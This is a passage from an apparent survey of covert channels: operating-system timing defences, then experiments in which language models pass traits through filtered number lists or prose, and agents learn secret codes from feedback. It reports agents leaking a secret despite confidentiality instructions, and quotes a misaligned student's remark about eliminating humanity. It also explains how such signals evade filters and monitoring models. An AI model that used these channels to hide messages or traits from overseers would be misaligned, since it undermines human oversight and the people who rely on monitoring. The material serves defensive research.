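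Based on these figures, Gligor recommends that engineers first try to eliminate every channel faster than 0.1 bits per second. If they can't eliminate one, they should reduce it to 1 bit per second or less where possible, and provide a way to audit it if it is still faster than 0.1. They can ignore channels slower than 0.1 bits per second. A system could pass with channels faster than 1 bit per second, as long as the manufacturer documented them.

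Engineers could narrow some channels with little loss of performance. Many systems numbered programs in sequence as they started, which allowed signalling at 10 to 500 bits per second in the same way as the lawyer's print jobs. Assigning the numbers at random made this rate negligible and barely affected performance. For channels that work by filling a table, engineers could delay the error message sent when the table is full. Ordinary programs seldom receive that message, so the delay hardly slows them down. Decoy programs that changed the shared values at random could also slow a channel, but they used processor time. Dividing memory into fixed shares closed some channels completely but often left part of the memory unused.

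Auditing covert channels was hard. Legitimate programs use the same operations that carry a signal, and the same operation may both send and receive. A user who spread a signal over several channels could make each one look like a constant string of 0s or 1s. Even when auditors detected a leak, they could not tell what had leaked if the sender had encrypted it. The Orange Book required only that auditing be possible, not that anyone do it.

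Gligor concedes that no specific policy justifies the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and argues that limits should depend on the data. For a store of 10,000 satellite images of farmland, even a channel of 10,000 bits per second could be acceptable, because it would leak less than 0.2% of the images in an hour and an audit would probably detect it. For a 64-bit encryption key used for eight hours, the limit would have to be about 0.002 bits per second.

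By these standards a language model's text is a fast channel. At the roughly 1.15 bits of entropy per token that Gaure and colleagues measured for Llama 2, a model that writes 50 tokens per second could send about 57 bits per second. To stay below 1 bit per second, it would have to write less than one token per second. The Orange Book did not require manufacturers to consider several channels working together, but a thousand copies of an agent, each leaking 1 bit every 10 seconds, could together send 100 bits per second. An operator therefore needs to limit the total leakage of each secret as well as the rate of each agent.

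### Virtual time and fuzzy time

A program needs a clock to read a timing channel, so one countermeasure is to deny it access to real time. In 1975 Steven Lipner proposed giving programs only virtual time, which advances with a program's own activity. If a program measures how long a calculation takes, it gets the same result whether the machine is busy or idle, so it learns nothing about the other programs. The scheme fails if the program or its owner can find out the real time another way, for instance if the owner looks at a watch while the output appears on a screen. It was also poorly suited to a shared machine whose users expected prompt answers, and Lipner gave no measurements.

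Wei-Ming Hu developed a more practical version, fuzzy time, for the VAX security kernel, which Digital Equipment Corporation designed to meet the A1 requirements. According to Hu, fast timing channels in the hardware made fuzzy time necessary. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* (1993) describes the main one. Several processors share a bus that connects them to the memory. In each millisecond, the sender signals a 1 by flooding the bus with requests or a 0 by making none. The receiver makes requests constantly and notices when they slow down. The channel can carry more than 1,000 bits per second.

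With fuzzy time, the kernel delays every event that a program could use as a clock, such as the signal that a disk has finished reading, and delivers these events together at random moments, on average 20 milliseconds apart. It also rounds the system time to the nearest tenth of a second. The receiver then gets about 50 readings per second rather than 1,000. Every processor has its own random clock, so the sender doesn't know when the readings happen and can't time its signals to match. The sender and receiver could try to put more bits into each signal, but doubling the number of possible signals adds only one bit per signal.

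Hu reported that fuzzy time reduced the channel to less than 10 bits per second and took 5% to 6% of processor capacity. Gray pointed out that the first figure came from an attack that Digital's own team had written and timed, so it was only a lower bound on the capacity. Neither Hu nor Gray could calculate the capacity itself, because even a tenth of a second allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible input sequences. Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, modeled such a system and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second with the same 20-millisecond average. That is five times the rate Digital's team had measured on the bus, which suggests that their test was a poor guide to how much the whole system could leak.

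Fuzzy time had other drawbacks. Programs that need an accurate clock, such as those that control machinery, cannot use it. Every disk request waits for one random tick on the way out and another on the way back. Hu measured how much work the system completed but not how long users waited. The method also needs so many random numbers that the designers settled for a weaker generator, and an attacker who could predict its output would recover much of the channel.

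Gray proposed probabilistic partitioning as an alternative to fuzzy time. Programs get an accurate clock that ticks every 10 milliseconds, and at each tick the hardware chooses at random between sharing the bus freely and giving each processor a fixed share. The operator decides how often each mode occurs. Using fixed shares all the time closes the channel completely but makes the bus least efficient. Unlike fuzzy time, this method lets the operator calculate exactly how much channel capacity remains for a given loss of speed.

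Virtual time may suit AI agents better than it suited the users of shared computers. An agent that analyses files overnight seldom needs to know the time, so its operator could replace the clock with a counter of executed instructions. This works only if the agent has no other source of time. An agent with internet access can get the time from any web server, and one that runs two tasks in parallel can keep a running count in one to time the other.

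### The Pump and one-way links

Military users often wanted to send data from a low system to a high one, which policy allowed, without letting anything flow back. But reliable communication needs acknowledgements. If the high system confirms each message, a Trojan horse there can signal to the low system by confirming some quickly and others slowly. Without confirmations, the low system can't detect which messages were lost.

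In 1993 Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed the Pump, a device that sits between the low and high systems. It stores each message from the low system, passes it on when the high system is ready, and sends its own acknowledgement to the low system after a random delay. The average delay follows the high system's recent speed, so that the low system doesn't send faster than the high one can receive. Suppose the Pump averages over the last 100 messages. If the Trojan horse in the high system holds back one confirmation by 100 milliseconds, the average delay on the low side grows by only 1 millisecond, which is hard to notice among random delays. Averaging over more messages lowers the residual capacity further, but the Pump then needs more storage and takes longer to react when the high system really slows down. Some capacity always remains, because a high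 system that stays slow must eventually slow the low one. Kang and Moskowitz designed the Pump so that it wouldn't increase average delays when no Trojan horse was present.

A one-way link removes the return path. The usual design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so no software fault can make data flow backwards. The link itself therefore has zero capacity in that direction. Because the receiver can't request lost messages again, the sender has to transmit everything several times or add enough redundancy for the receiver to repair the errors.

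Both devices have a clear use with AI. An operator could feed an untrusted model fresh documents over a one-way link and let staff read its answers on a screen in a closed room. For most uses, though, the answers have to leave the room, and the link doesn't help with those. Neither device helps when a student trains on a teacher's outputs, because the trait travels with the data in the permitted direction. The devices protect the receiver's secrets, but here the developer needs to protect the receiver from the sender.

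### Time protection in seL4

The seL4 proof did not cover timing channels. In 2019 Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser added what they called time protection to the kernel. It removes the differences that a clock would reveal, without interfering with the clocks themselves.

Each partition uses only its own section of the large cache that several processor cores share. The caches inside a core are too small to divide, so the kernel empties them whenever it switches partitions. Emptying a cache takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data. That delay could itself carry a signal, so the kernel always waits until a fixed time has passed. Each partition also gets its own copy of the kernel, because two partitions that share the kernel's code could signal through the traces it leaves in the cache.

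Ge and colleagues tested time protection on Arm and Intel processors by running attacks and checking whether the receiver's measurements still depended on the sender. Most of the channels disappeared, with a modest loss of speed. On the Intel processor a small channel remained, probably through the prefetcher, hardware that predicts which data a program will need next and that the kernel could not fully reset. Time protection also doesn't cover the bus when partitions run simultaneously on different cores, so the channel that concerned Hu would still be open. The remedy is to run only one client's programs at a time, as Gligor had suggested for shared processors, but this leaves cores idle.

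This suits operators of AI agents better than fuzzy time, because it works regardless of what the agent's code does and leaves the agent with an accurate clock. It doesn't yet cover the whole machine, since the tests were on ordinary processors and most large models run on graphics processors. Until someone shows the same result for graphics processors, it is safer to run an untrusted model's code on its own machine.

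### Decline and revival

Only a handful of products ever received A1, the highest rating. SCOMP was the first, and Digital cancelled the VAX security kernel before it went on sale. Evaluations took years, the hardware became outdated in the meantime, and there were few buyers outside government. As personal computers spread, fewer people shared a machine with someone they distrusted. Around 2000, the international Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book.

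Cloud computing brought the problem back, because strangers now rent parts of the same machine. In 2009 Thomas Ristenpart and colleagues showed that an attacker could get a virtual machine placed on the same computer as a chosen victim's in Amazon's cloud and learn about the victim's activity through the shared hardware. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) returned to fuzzy time as a defence, this time for Xen, a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer. The defence was harder to apply there because Xen's processors let every program read a counter of processor cycles, a far finer clock than the ones Hu had to deal with.

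The Spectre attacks, published in January 2018, made covert channels a concern for nearly everyone with a computer. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it loaded stay in the cache. An attacker can make the processor read a secret and load a part of memory that depends on it, then find out which part by timing memory accesses. The discarded instructions act as the sender of a covert channel that runs through the cache. This can work even if no program involved has a fault in the usual sense, and a proof about software that assumes an idealised processor would not reveal the problem.

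Browser makers responded by reducing the precision of the clocks available to web pages, which is again Hu's approach. This was only a partial remedy, because web pages have many other ways to measure time, including video subtitles, which a page can schedule to the millisecond. Universities still teach the older methods. A May 2026 lecture in UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* lists Kemmerer's matrix among the ways to detect covert channels, along with noninterference and information flow analysis.

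### Where the missing specification matters

Engineers can use these tools on a learned model even though it has no complete specification. Partitioning, one-way links, the Pump and time protection all treat the untrusted program as a black box, so it makes little difference whether a person wrote it or training produced it. The manufacturers never had specifications for the untrusted programs either. The tools do need a specification of the system around the program. In an AI pipeline, that system includes caches, file stores, message routers and schedulers, and engineers can apply the matrix to these. The work should also take less than two programmer-years now, because AI agents can read source code and fill in most of the matrix, provided that the untrusted model is not the one doing it.

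The missing specification matters in two places, and the first is the output that the pipeline exists to produce. An operating system can assign program numbers at random because their values don't matter, and an operator can likewise let trusted software choose an agent's file names, the order of its entries and when its answers appear. But the model itself has to choose the wording of an answer or the content of training data. Engineers in the 1980s faced the same limit with any program that had permission to send messages. They could often withhold that permission, but few people would run a language model without it.

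An operator may also put a model in the supervisor's place, for example to filter another model's messages or decide which files it may open. The search for covert channels assumed that engineers could list everything the supervisor reads and changes. With a model in that role, they would have to mark every attribute it can observe as read, and the matrix would fill with potential channels that nobody could rule out. An operator can avoid this by enforcing the boundaries with ordinary code and letting the monitoring model only stop messages. Even then, the decision to stop or pass a message can carry one bit to anyone who sees it.

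## Experiments in which one model trains on another's output

Since no formula predicts how much of a teacher model's trait will reach a student through training data, researchers have measured it by training students on a teacher's output and then asking them questions.

### Owls in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduced the number-list experiment that most later work builds on. The researchers gave the teacher, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 nano, a system prompt stating that it loved owls and thought about them all the time, and had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter that kept only number lists discarded between 23% and 38% of the answers, depending on which trait the teacher was given. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked this student for its favourite animal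 in many different ways.

The two controls were the original model with no fine-tuning and a student trained on numbers that the same model generated without a system prompt. The second control tests whether training on any numbers changes a model's answers about animals. The owl student chose owls more than 60% of the time, according to *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a Live Science article on the version that *Nature* published in April 2026. Students of a neutral teacher chose owls 12% of the time. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect for other animals and for trees, and with program code or worked maths problems in place of numbers.

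Harmful traits passed in the same way. A student of a misaligned teacher also became misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. In another test, the misaligned teacher wrote its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only answers that were correct and looked harmless. Students of this teacher gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of ordinary teachers didn't. One student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, replied that "the best way to end suffering is by eliminating humanity".

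To check whether the filter had missed something, Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and asked language models to classify them. Neither method reliably revealed the trait. Putting the examples into a model's context, instead of training on them, didn't reveal it either. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so most of the signal seems to lie in their order rather than in a few numbers associated with owls.

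The strongest evidence against an overlooked clue in the number lists is that the trait usually did not transfer when the student was a different model. If the lists had contained a hidden reference to owls, other capable models should have picked it up too. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and transfer also failed between most of the GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

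### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change to its weights, Δ_T. For some input, such as a list of numbers, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ_T, where J is a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student now trains to match the teacher's output on that input by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to how much this reduces the mismatch. If squared error measures the mismatch, one small step changes the student's weights by

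Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T,

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The dot product of the two changes is positive if they point in broadly the same direction, and here it is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the new trait doesn't change the teacher's output on that input, the student doesn't move. Otherwise, it moves towards the teacher. The argument holds even when the input is unrelated to the trait.

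Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its liking for owls is a, and the number it writes is a + b. Training raises the teacher's a by 1, so its number also rises by 1. A student trained only to match that number raises both weights by 0.5, because both affect the number equally, so its liking for owls rises half as much as the teacher's did. If the student's number were b − a instead, the same training would raise b by 0.5 and lower a by 0.5, so its liking for owls would fall. Two copies of one network start with the same relation between weights and outputs, but separately trained networks generally don't.

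The theorem covers a single small step in which the student matches the teacher's unfiltered output probabilities, but the owl experiment used many steps, sampled text and a filter. The theorem also doesn't specify how large the effect is, so it would still hold if the student's liking for owls rose by an amount too small to measure.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes a version of a simpler experiment, which shows that the effect can be large. A small teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits, but also has extra outputs that play no part in the task. A student network starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains only to match these extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then classifies digits well above chance, although it has never trained on images of digits. A student that starts from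 different random weights stays at chance.

### Predicting transfer before training

Madl used this small network to test whether a developer could predict the amount of transfer. The proposed measure, coverage, is the cosine of the angle between the student's first training step and the change that gave the teacher its trait. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and a developer can calculate it without training the student. Across 54 kinds of noise, the ranking by coverage closely matched the ranking by transfer (correlation about 0.95).

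Madl then predicted the results for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, and the predictions were off by about 6 percentage points on average. Madl had expected little transfer from one kind, made of fine-grained patterns, because digits are smooth shapes. But using coverage, Madl predicted that the student would classify 81.5% of digits correctly, and it classified 82.5% correctly.

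Coverage was much less useful in language models. In one test, the teacher was more likely than usual to write a particular word, such as "seven", and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every word except that one. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the student's probability of writing the word still rose from less than 0.0001 to about 0.5.

The reason lies in the model's last layer, which has a row of numbers for each token and scores the token by comparing its row with the model's internal state. There are far more tokens than numbers in a row, so related words have overlapping rows. Training that makes "six" and "eight" more likely therefore also makes "seven" more likely. When Madl edited the row for "seven" to remove the overlap, the word's probability fell below 0.001 and the rest of the model's behaviour barely changed.

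These overlaps are similar in models trained on similar text, so the trait passed just as well to a student from a separate training run. Coverage was only about a quarter as high for that student, so low coverage was not a reliable sign of safety.

Madl also tested sycophancy, here a tendency to agree with false claims. The student showed about 63% of the teacher's effect, even though the comparison left out words that directly express agreement or correction. The earlier layers carried this trait, and coverage should work there, but it was only slightly positive and didn't predict how much of the trait the student would acquire. Madl concludes that no check before training works for any of the naturally occurring channels in the study.

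These tests are less strict than the owl experiment, because the data still contained words closely related to the missing word, or the kinds of claims that trigger sycophancy. When Madl trained a teacher model to prefer one digit and used number lists, the overlap between rows accounted for only a small effect, with a final probability of about 0.017. Something else probably transmits most of the trait in number lists.

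### What carries a trait in number lists

An early explanation was that certain numbers happen to be connected with certain animals inside the model. In 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues showed that traits still passed between models after they had excluded such numbers. They traced the signal to "divergence tokens", which occur at the rare positions in a list where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises their result as showing that leaving these positions out of training mostly removes the transfer. A list of a hundred tokens might therefore contain only a few that matter, and nobody can identify them by reading the list.

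This explains where the signal is but not why it changes a student's answers about animals. In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues proposed a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. While a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to these activations can change the model's behaviour, for example by making it more cheerful. Blank and colleagues calculated a steering vector for each trait by averaging the changes that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activations.

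They first replaced the teacher's system prompt with the vector, and the teacher still produced numbers that passed on the trait. When they kept the prompt and removed the vector, nearly all the transfer disappeared. They then found that training had changed the student in much the same direction as the vector. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the trait.

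The account also explains why some traits don't pass. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals and found that the trait tended to pass if adding the vector to an untrained model made it name the animal. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the model's stated preference, and students didn't acquire the preference. Even a random vector had a detectable effect on a student, but the student's preferences changed only if the vector could change the preferences the untrained model stated. A vector from one model also did little to predict another model's numbers, which fits the finding that traits fail to pass between different base models.

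The effect depended on how the student was trained. Blank and colleagues compared three models, and in all three the effect appeared with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights, as Nief and colleagues had also found. It also required an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the signal, although other researchers report transfer after more careful tuning. Larger LoRA additions seem to need a greater number of distinct examples, so the failures may not be absolute. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, makes the effect stronger.

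The vector doesn't account for everything. Adding the student's vector to an untrained Qwen model didn't fully reproduce the effect of training, and a Google Gemma model acquired traits much less readily than Qwen.

### Adding up weak signals

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general explanation, which doesn't need a teacher to write the data. Let s be a system prompt that describes a trait, p a user's prompt and r a response. They give each example the score

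Δ = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p),

which measures how much more likely the response becomes when the model has the system prompt. If telling a model to love owls raises the probability of some list of numbers by 10%, the score is about 0.14 bits. Responses that praise owls have very high scores, but most unrelated responses also have a small positive or negative one.

If the teacher writes the data with the system prompt, the data's average score is the relative entropy between the teacher's output with the prompt and its output without it. Cachin used the same kind of quantity for hidden messages. It is positive if the prompt affects the output at all, in which case the teacher's lists of numbers must lean towards the trait on average.

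To explain why this matters to the student, Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that log probabilities are approximately linear:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r).

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is a list of the same length that depends only on the example. About 10,000 numbers per list give a reasonable approximation. A trait corresponds to a direction, the difference between φ with the system prompt and φ without one. Fine-tuning shifts the model roughly along the sum of the ψ lists in the data. If the ψ lists of many examples point slightly in the trait's direction, the fine-tuned model behaves as though it had the system prompt.

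This also shows why a large dataset can carry a signal that no single example reveals. The total lean grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the total noise grows only with the square root of that number. If the average lean of an example is 3% as large as the random variation between examples, the total lean is 0.3 times as large as the total noise after 100 examples and 3 times as large after 10,000.

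Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. They scored the responses using a model with a system prompt, subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred one's, and trained students only on the pairs with the largest differences. In one test, the system prompt told the model to answer in Spanish. Students trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish without being prompted to, even though the original data contained no Spanish. The same method passed on a liking for an animal and the persona of an evil ruler.

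Unlike the owl numbers, the selected data also worked on students from other model families. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, explain this by also assuming that different models have similar ψ lists. Other researchers have since used the method on a public preference dataset. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), selected subsets made several students more sycophantic or more misaligned than random subsets did.

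In these experiments, the sender is whoever chooses the examples. Every response could come from an honest person or model, so checking who wrote the data would not reveal a problem.

### Prose that works across model families

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed traits between model families through ordinary text in *Phantom Transfer*. The teacher models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered everyday requests from a public dataset. A system prompt told the teacher to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and the request asked for a short answer. The researchers then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the target, or in which a language model found any sign of favour in three separate readings.

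The remaining answers look ordinary. In an earlier version of the experiment, the prompt was to name a colour that best describes joy. The teacher that favoured Catholicism answered "Gold", and the one that favoured the UK answered "Cornflower blue".

Draganov and colleagues asked each student 50 versions of questions like "Name your favourite religion". After training on Gemma's answers, a Qwen3-14B student named Reagan in 96% of answers about leaders, and a Llama-3.1-8B student did so in 74%. For Catholicism, the figures were 12% and 40%. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the special prompt never named either. The trait therefore passed between model families, but its strength was hard to predict. It still passed to students after most attempts to clean the data.

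Students picked up more of the trait when the requests left the teacher more freedom in its answers, as the entropy limit on text would suggest. After training on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended requests, such as ones for a story, a student named Catholicism in more than half of its answers. The figure was below 20% after training on the same number of answers to moderately open-ended requests.

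Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn common associations from the text they train on, so that subtle wording points many of them to the same target. They also tried to reproduce the effect with steering vectors. The steered teachers wrote text that openly praised the target, and the researchers didn't filter it, yet in most settings students named the target or something similar in fewer than 20% of answers. The mechanism Blank and colleagues found for numbers may therefore not be the main one for prose.

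### Three ways to pass on a trait

Shah, Chooi and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, compared training on text, training on the teacher's probabilities, and reading text in context. They wanted to know how much a deliberate sender could achieve by choosing its most effective outputs, so they selected responses using the score from Aden-Ali and colleagues, averaged over each response's tokens.

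The text-training experiment repeated the number experiment with a Qwen model and 19 animals. The 10,000 lists with the highest scores passed on traits more strongly than 10,000 random lists, while those with the lowest scores had almost no effect for most animals. Selecting lists by score even made it possible to transmit the elephant and dog traits, which had seemed impossible.

The researchers then compared numbers with prose using a second score, which they treat as a rough stand-in for what a person could notice. They calculated the typical difference in activations between text that shows a trait and text that doesn't, and measured how far each example pointed in that direction. Prose examples with high scores passed on more of the trait, so an attentive reader might have found the signal, but the score did not predict how much of the trait number lists passed on. The signal in number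 lists therefore appears harder for people to detect. However, selecting examples did not make number lists transfer the trait between Qwen models of two sizes, though it strengthened the effect of prose between the same two models. The conclusion about people is indirect because no human readers took part, and transfer between these two models may be impossible with numbers.

Under on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each token. The trait Shah and colleagues studied was a habit of answering English requests in another language. They set the teacher's probabilities for all tokens in that language to zero, so an overseer who read the training data would have seen only English prompts and the student's own English responses.

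The student models trained on 50 prompts selected from 5,000 and were then tested on 20 new English prompts. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model taught a 3-billion-parameter one, the student answered in Hindi 83% of the time after training on the selected prompts, compared with 44% for random prompts. When a larger Qwen model taught a smaller one, the student answered in Chinese 25% of the time with selected prompts and 9% with random ones. The lowest-scoring prompts produced no transfer. When teacher and student were the same model, random prompts often did as well as selected ones, so selection mattered most where the channel was weak.

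The in-context experiment involved no training. A Gemma model wrote 100 general system prompts, and another model wrote 100 difficult choices between two options, such as whether a company should use Amazon's or Google's cloud. A language model checked every pairing of prompt and choice for bias three times, and the researchers dropped any pairing it judged biased even once. Without any of these prompts, Gemma picked its less favoured option about 3% of the time. With the most effective apparently neutral prompt for each choice, the average rose to 58%.

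One such prompt described a warm counsellor who favours growth and innovation. It mentioned neither company, yet Gemma's choice of Google's cloud went from 0 of 25 trials to all 25. A reader who knew the question might have guessed the direction. The 58% is a best case, because the researchers tried many prompts and kept the most effective one for each choice. A random prompt that passed the judge reached only 15%, and selecting prompts by the model's probabilities for the two options reached 45%. The judge was a weak check because its verdict matched the prompt's actual effect in only about a fifth of all combinations.

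Shah and colleagues also showed that innocent-looking examples in the context can cause wider harm. A sender wrote question-and-answer pairs under a hidden influence, such as a taste for risky sports, and revised them until a monitor that had been given the goal detected little sign of it. After reading 10 or 20 pairs, Google's Gemini 3 models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 5% to 12% of the time, and almost never after ordinary examples. Another test was based on the steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues. Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families wrote system prompts that led copies of themselves to pick a chosen codeword but did not affect other models this way.

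### What the code is, and what disturbs it

The code in these experiments is whatever makes the same data mean the same thing to both models, and it differs between carriers.

| Carrier | What the two models have to share | Works between families |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | Nearly the same starting weights | Rarely |
| Filtered prose | Associations learned from similar text | Yes, with varying strength |
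| Selected preference pairs | A similar representation of text | Yes |
| Probabilities without the trait word | Similar overlaps between words in the last layer | Yes, if both use the same tokens |

A developer can therefore block most of the influence carried by number sequences by using a student model from a different family than the teacher, but this would do little to block influence carried by prose. Most useful training data resembles prose more than random numbers.

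Models that share a code also need enough training to use it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared versions of a model from different stages of its initial training. A teacher's ability to encode a preference in numbers and a student's ability to respond to it both grew with training, and they could grow at different rates. A test that uses an early version of the student may therefore miss a signal that a later version would pick up.

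Much of the noise comes from sampling, because the student sees one random answer from the teacher instead of the teacher's probabilities for every alternative. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) examines why experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples. According to the study, an error that is almost invisible in a single training step can dominate the result after many steps. Simple averaging is therefore too optimistic as a model of how a student learns from the data.

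Clean data seems to do more than add random noise. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. If the clean answers had only added noise, the larger set should have worked better, so the clean answers may have pulled the student back towards its normal behaviour. Adding clean data weakens the channel, but adding more of the same mixture does not.

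*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes acquired a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. A test that looks only for the exact trait would classify such a student as unaffected. It would also underestimate how much information passed between the models, because errors in the transfer are often not random.

### How few bits a trait needs

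The owl result gives an estimate of how much information about the teacher reaches the student. Suppose a teacher is equally likely to love owls or to be neutral, and an observer asks its student once for a favourite animal. If the student says "owl" 60% of the time after training on an owl-loving teacher's output and 12% of the time after training on a neutral one's, the answer carries about 0.19 bits about which teacher it was. After a few dozen answers, the observer would almost certainly know. A single training run therefore passed on nearly all of the one bit that distinguishes the two teachers, through a dataset that could hold almost a million bits.

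Specifying one of 19 familiar animals would take only about 4.25 bits, so even a carrier that holds very little information may be enough to transmit a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass through the scores a judge model gives a student's answers. A carrier that holds more information may strengthen the effect without changing its nature. In experiments with misaligned teachers, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the teacher determined the direction of the change and the data determined its size.

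The small number of bits is enough only if the student already has the trait as a possibility, and some recent results go beyond such cases. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters in words rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after it was trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The teacher had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. The student could already count letters to some extent, so training may only have strengthened an existing skill. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites transfer of the ability to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, and no student could have known those outputs beforehand. That transfer requires more than choosing among familiar traits, which suggests that developers should not rely on the channel being too narrow to carry anything new.

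### How far the results reach

In most of these experiments, the teacher passes on a simple preference, and even these results are hard to interpret. A student that says its favourite animal is an owl may have acquired the preference or only a tendency to mention owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that studies with owl-loving teachers can't distinguish the two. Blank and colleagues report that their cat-loving students never named cats as their least favourite animal, which suggests a real preference in that case. The results on misalignment and sycophancy are harder to explain as a tendency to mention particular things.

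The experimenters also chose the traits, usually by writing them into a system prompt that told the teacher to think about little else. A trait that arises by accident in training might be weaker or affect the model's output differently. Shah and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what a deliberate sender could do, because current models don't seem able to pick their most effective outputs without help.

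Many of the models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems in use, but larger models are not obviously less susceptible. When Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on the same answers, the largest came to like more of the 30 public figures tested than either of the smaller models did.

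## Experiments in which models read each other's messages

Agents' weights stay fixed while they exchange messages, so anything one agent learns about another has to stay in its context, as a record of earlier exchanges. Several studies have tested whether such agents can pass a secret in messages that look ordinary. Some tell a model to hide a message, some reward a result that is easier to reach by leaking the secret, and a few do neither. Success under one of these conditions is weak evidence about what models would do under the others.

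### Learning a code from one bit of feedback

*Despite Instructions*, from September 2026, tested the effect of a reward. In its basic game, the sender sees a secret with four possible values and picks one of four summaries of the same inspection report, all with the same meaning. The receiver reads the chosen summary and guesses the secret. Both agents then learn whether the guess was right, but the sender never sees the guess and the receiver never sees the secret. The sender is told to keep the secret confidential, but both agents are also told to maximise the team's score, and the team scores only when the receiver guesses correctly.

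Four summaries can be matched with four secrets in 24 ways, and any of them works if both agents use it. Picking one takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits of information, and each round of feedback gives at most one bit. A receiver with no prior expectations therefore needs more than four rounds on average to be sure of the code, although three lucky guesses can reveal it sooner. If the sender never changed its code, an ideal receiver that tracked every code still possible would be right 71% of the time after four rounds and 97% after eight.

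The researchers ran 15 games of 24 rounds for each of nine pairings of models. In six pairings, the receiver's final accuracy was above the 25% expected from blind guessing. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 95%. They learned more slowly than the ideal receiver. In another set of games, Sol pairs reached 54% after eight rounds and 88% after 24. Results also depended on which model had which role. With Sol as the receiver and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the sender, final accuracy was 49% to 65% in different sets of games. With the roles reversed, Sonnet made the same guess in every final check.

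An accuracy of 95% on a four-way secret conveys 1.63 bits per round, even if errors fall evenly on the three wrong answers. The Sol pairs conveyed about 0.27 bits after eight rounds, and Sonnet's messages conveyed between 0.2 and 0.5 bits to Sol at the end. The secret holds only 2 bits, so the best pair came close to the maximum this game can measure. A longer secret might have revealed a higher rate.

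Two controls show that the agents relied on feedback and on memory of earlier rounds. The researchers took 20 Sol games that had run for eight rounds and continued each one twice, once with further feedback and once without. Accuracy rose to 88% with feedback and stayed at 58% without it. In other games, they cleared one agent's history before every round. Accuracy fell to 25% when they cleared the receiver's history and to 39% when they cleared the sender's. The second figure was higher because the sender still tended to use one particular sentence for one secret. Lampson's first requirement, that a confined program keep no memory between calls, would have stopped nearly all of this leak.

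A receiver's accuracy can also understate how much information the messages already contain. When the researchers worked out each game's final code and applied it to messages from the fourth round, they recovered the secret about 10 percentage points more often than the receiver had at the time. Someone who stores an agent's messages may therefore be able to read more from them later.

### Codes that both models expect

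Schroeder de Witt's argument about short messages assumes that two agents can settle on a code without negotiating. *Despite Instructions* tested this by asking separate copies of Sol to match numbered values with sentences. For four sentences about the weather, senders and receivers always chose the same order. When a sender used that order, a new receiver identified every secret before getting any feedback. When the sender used a conflicting order, the receiver got every secret wrong at first but had learned the new code by the eighth round.

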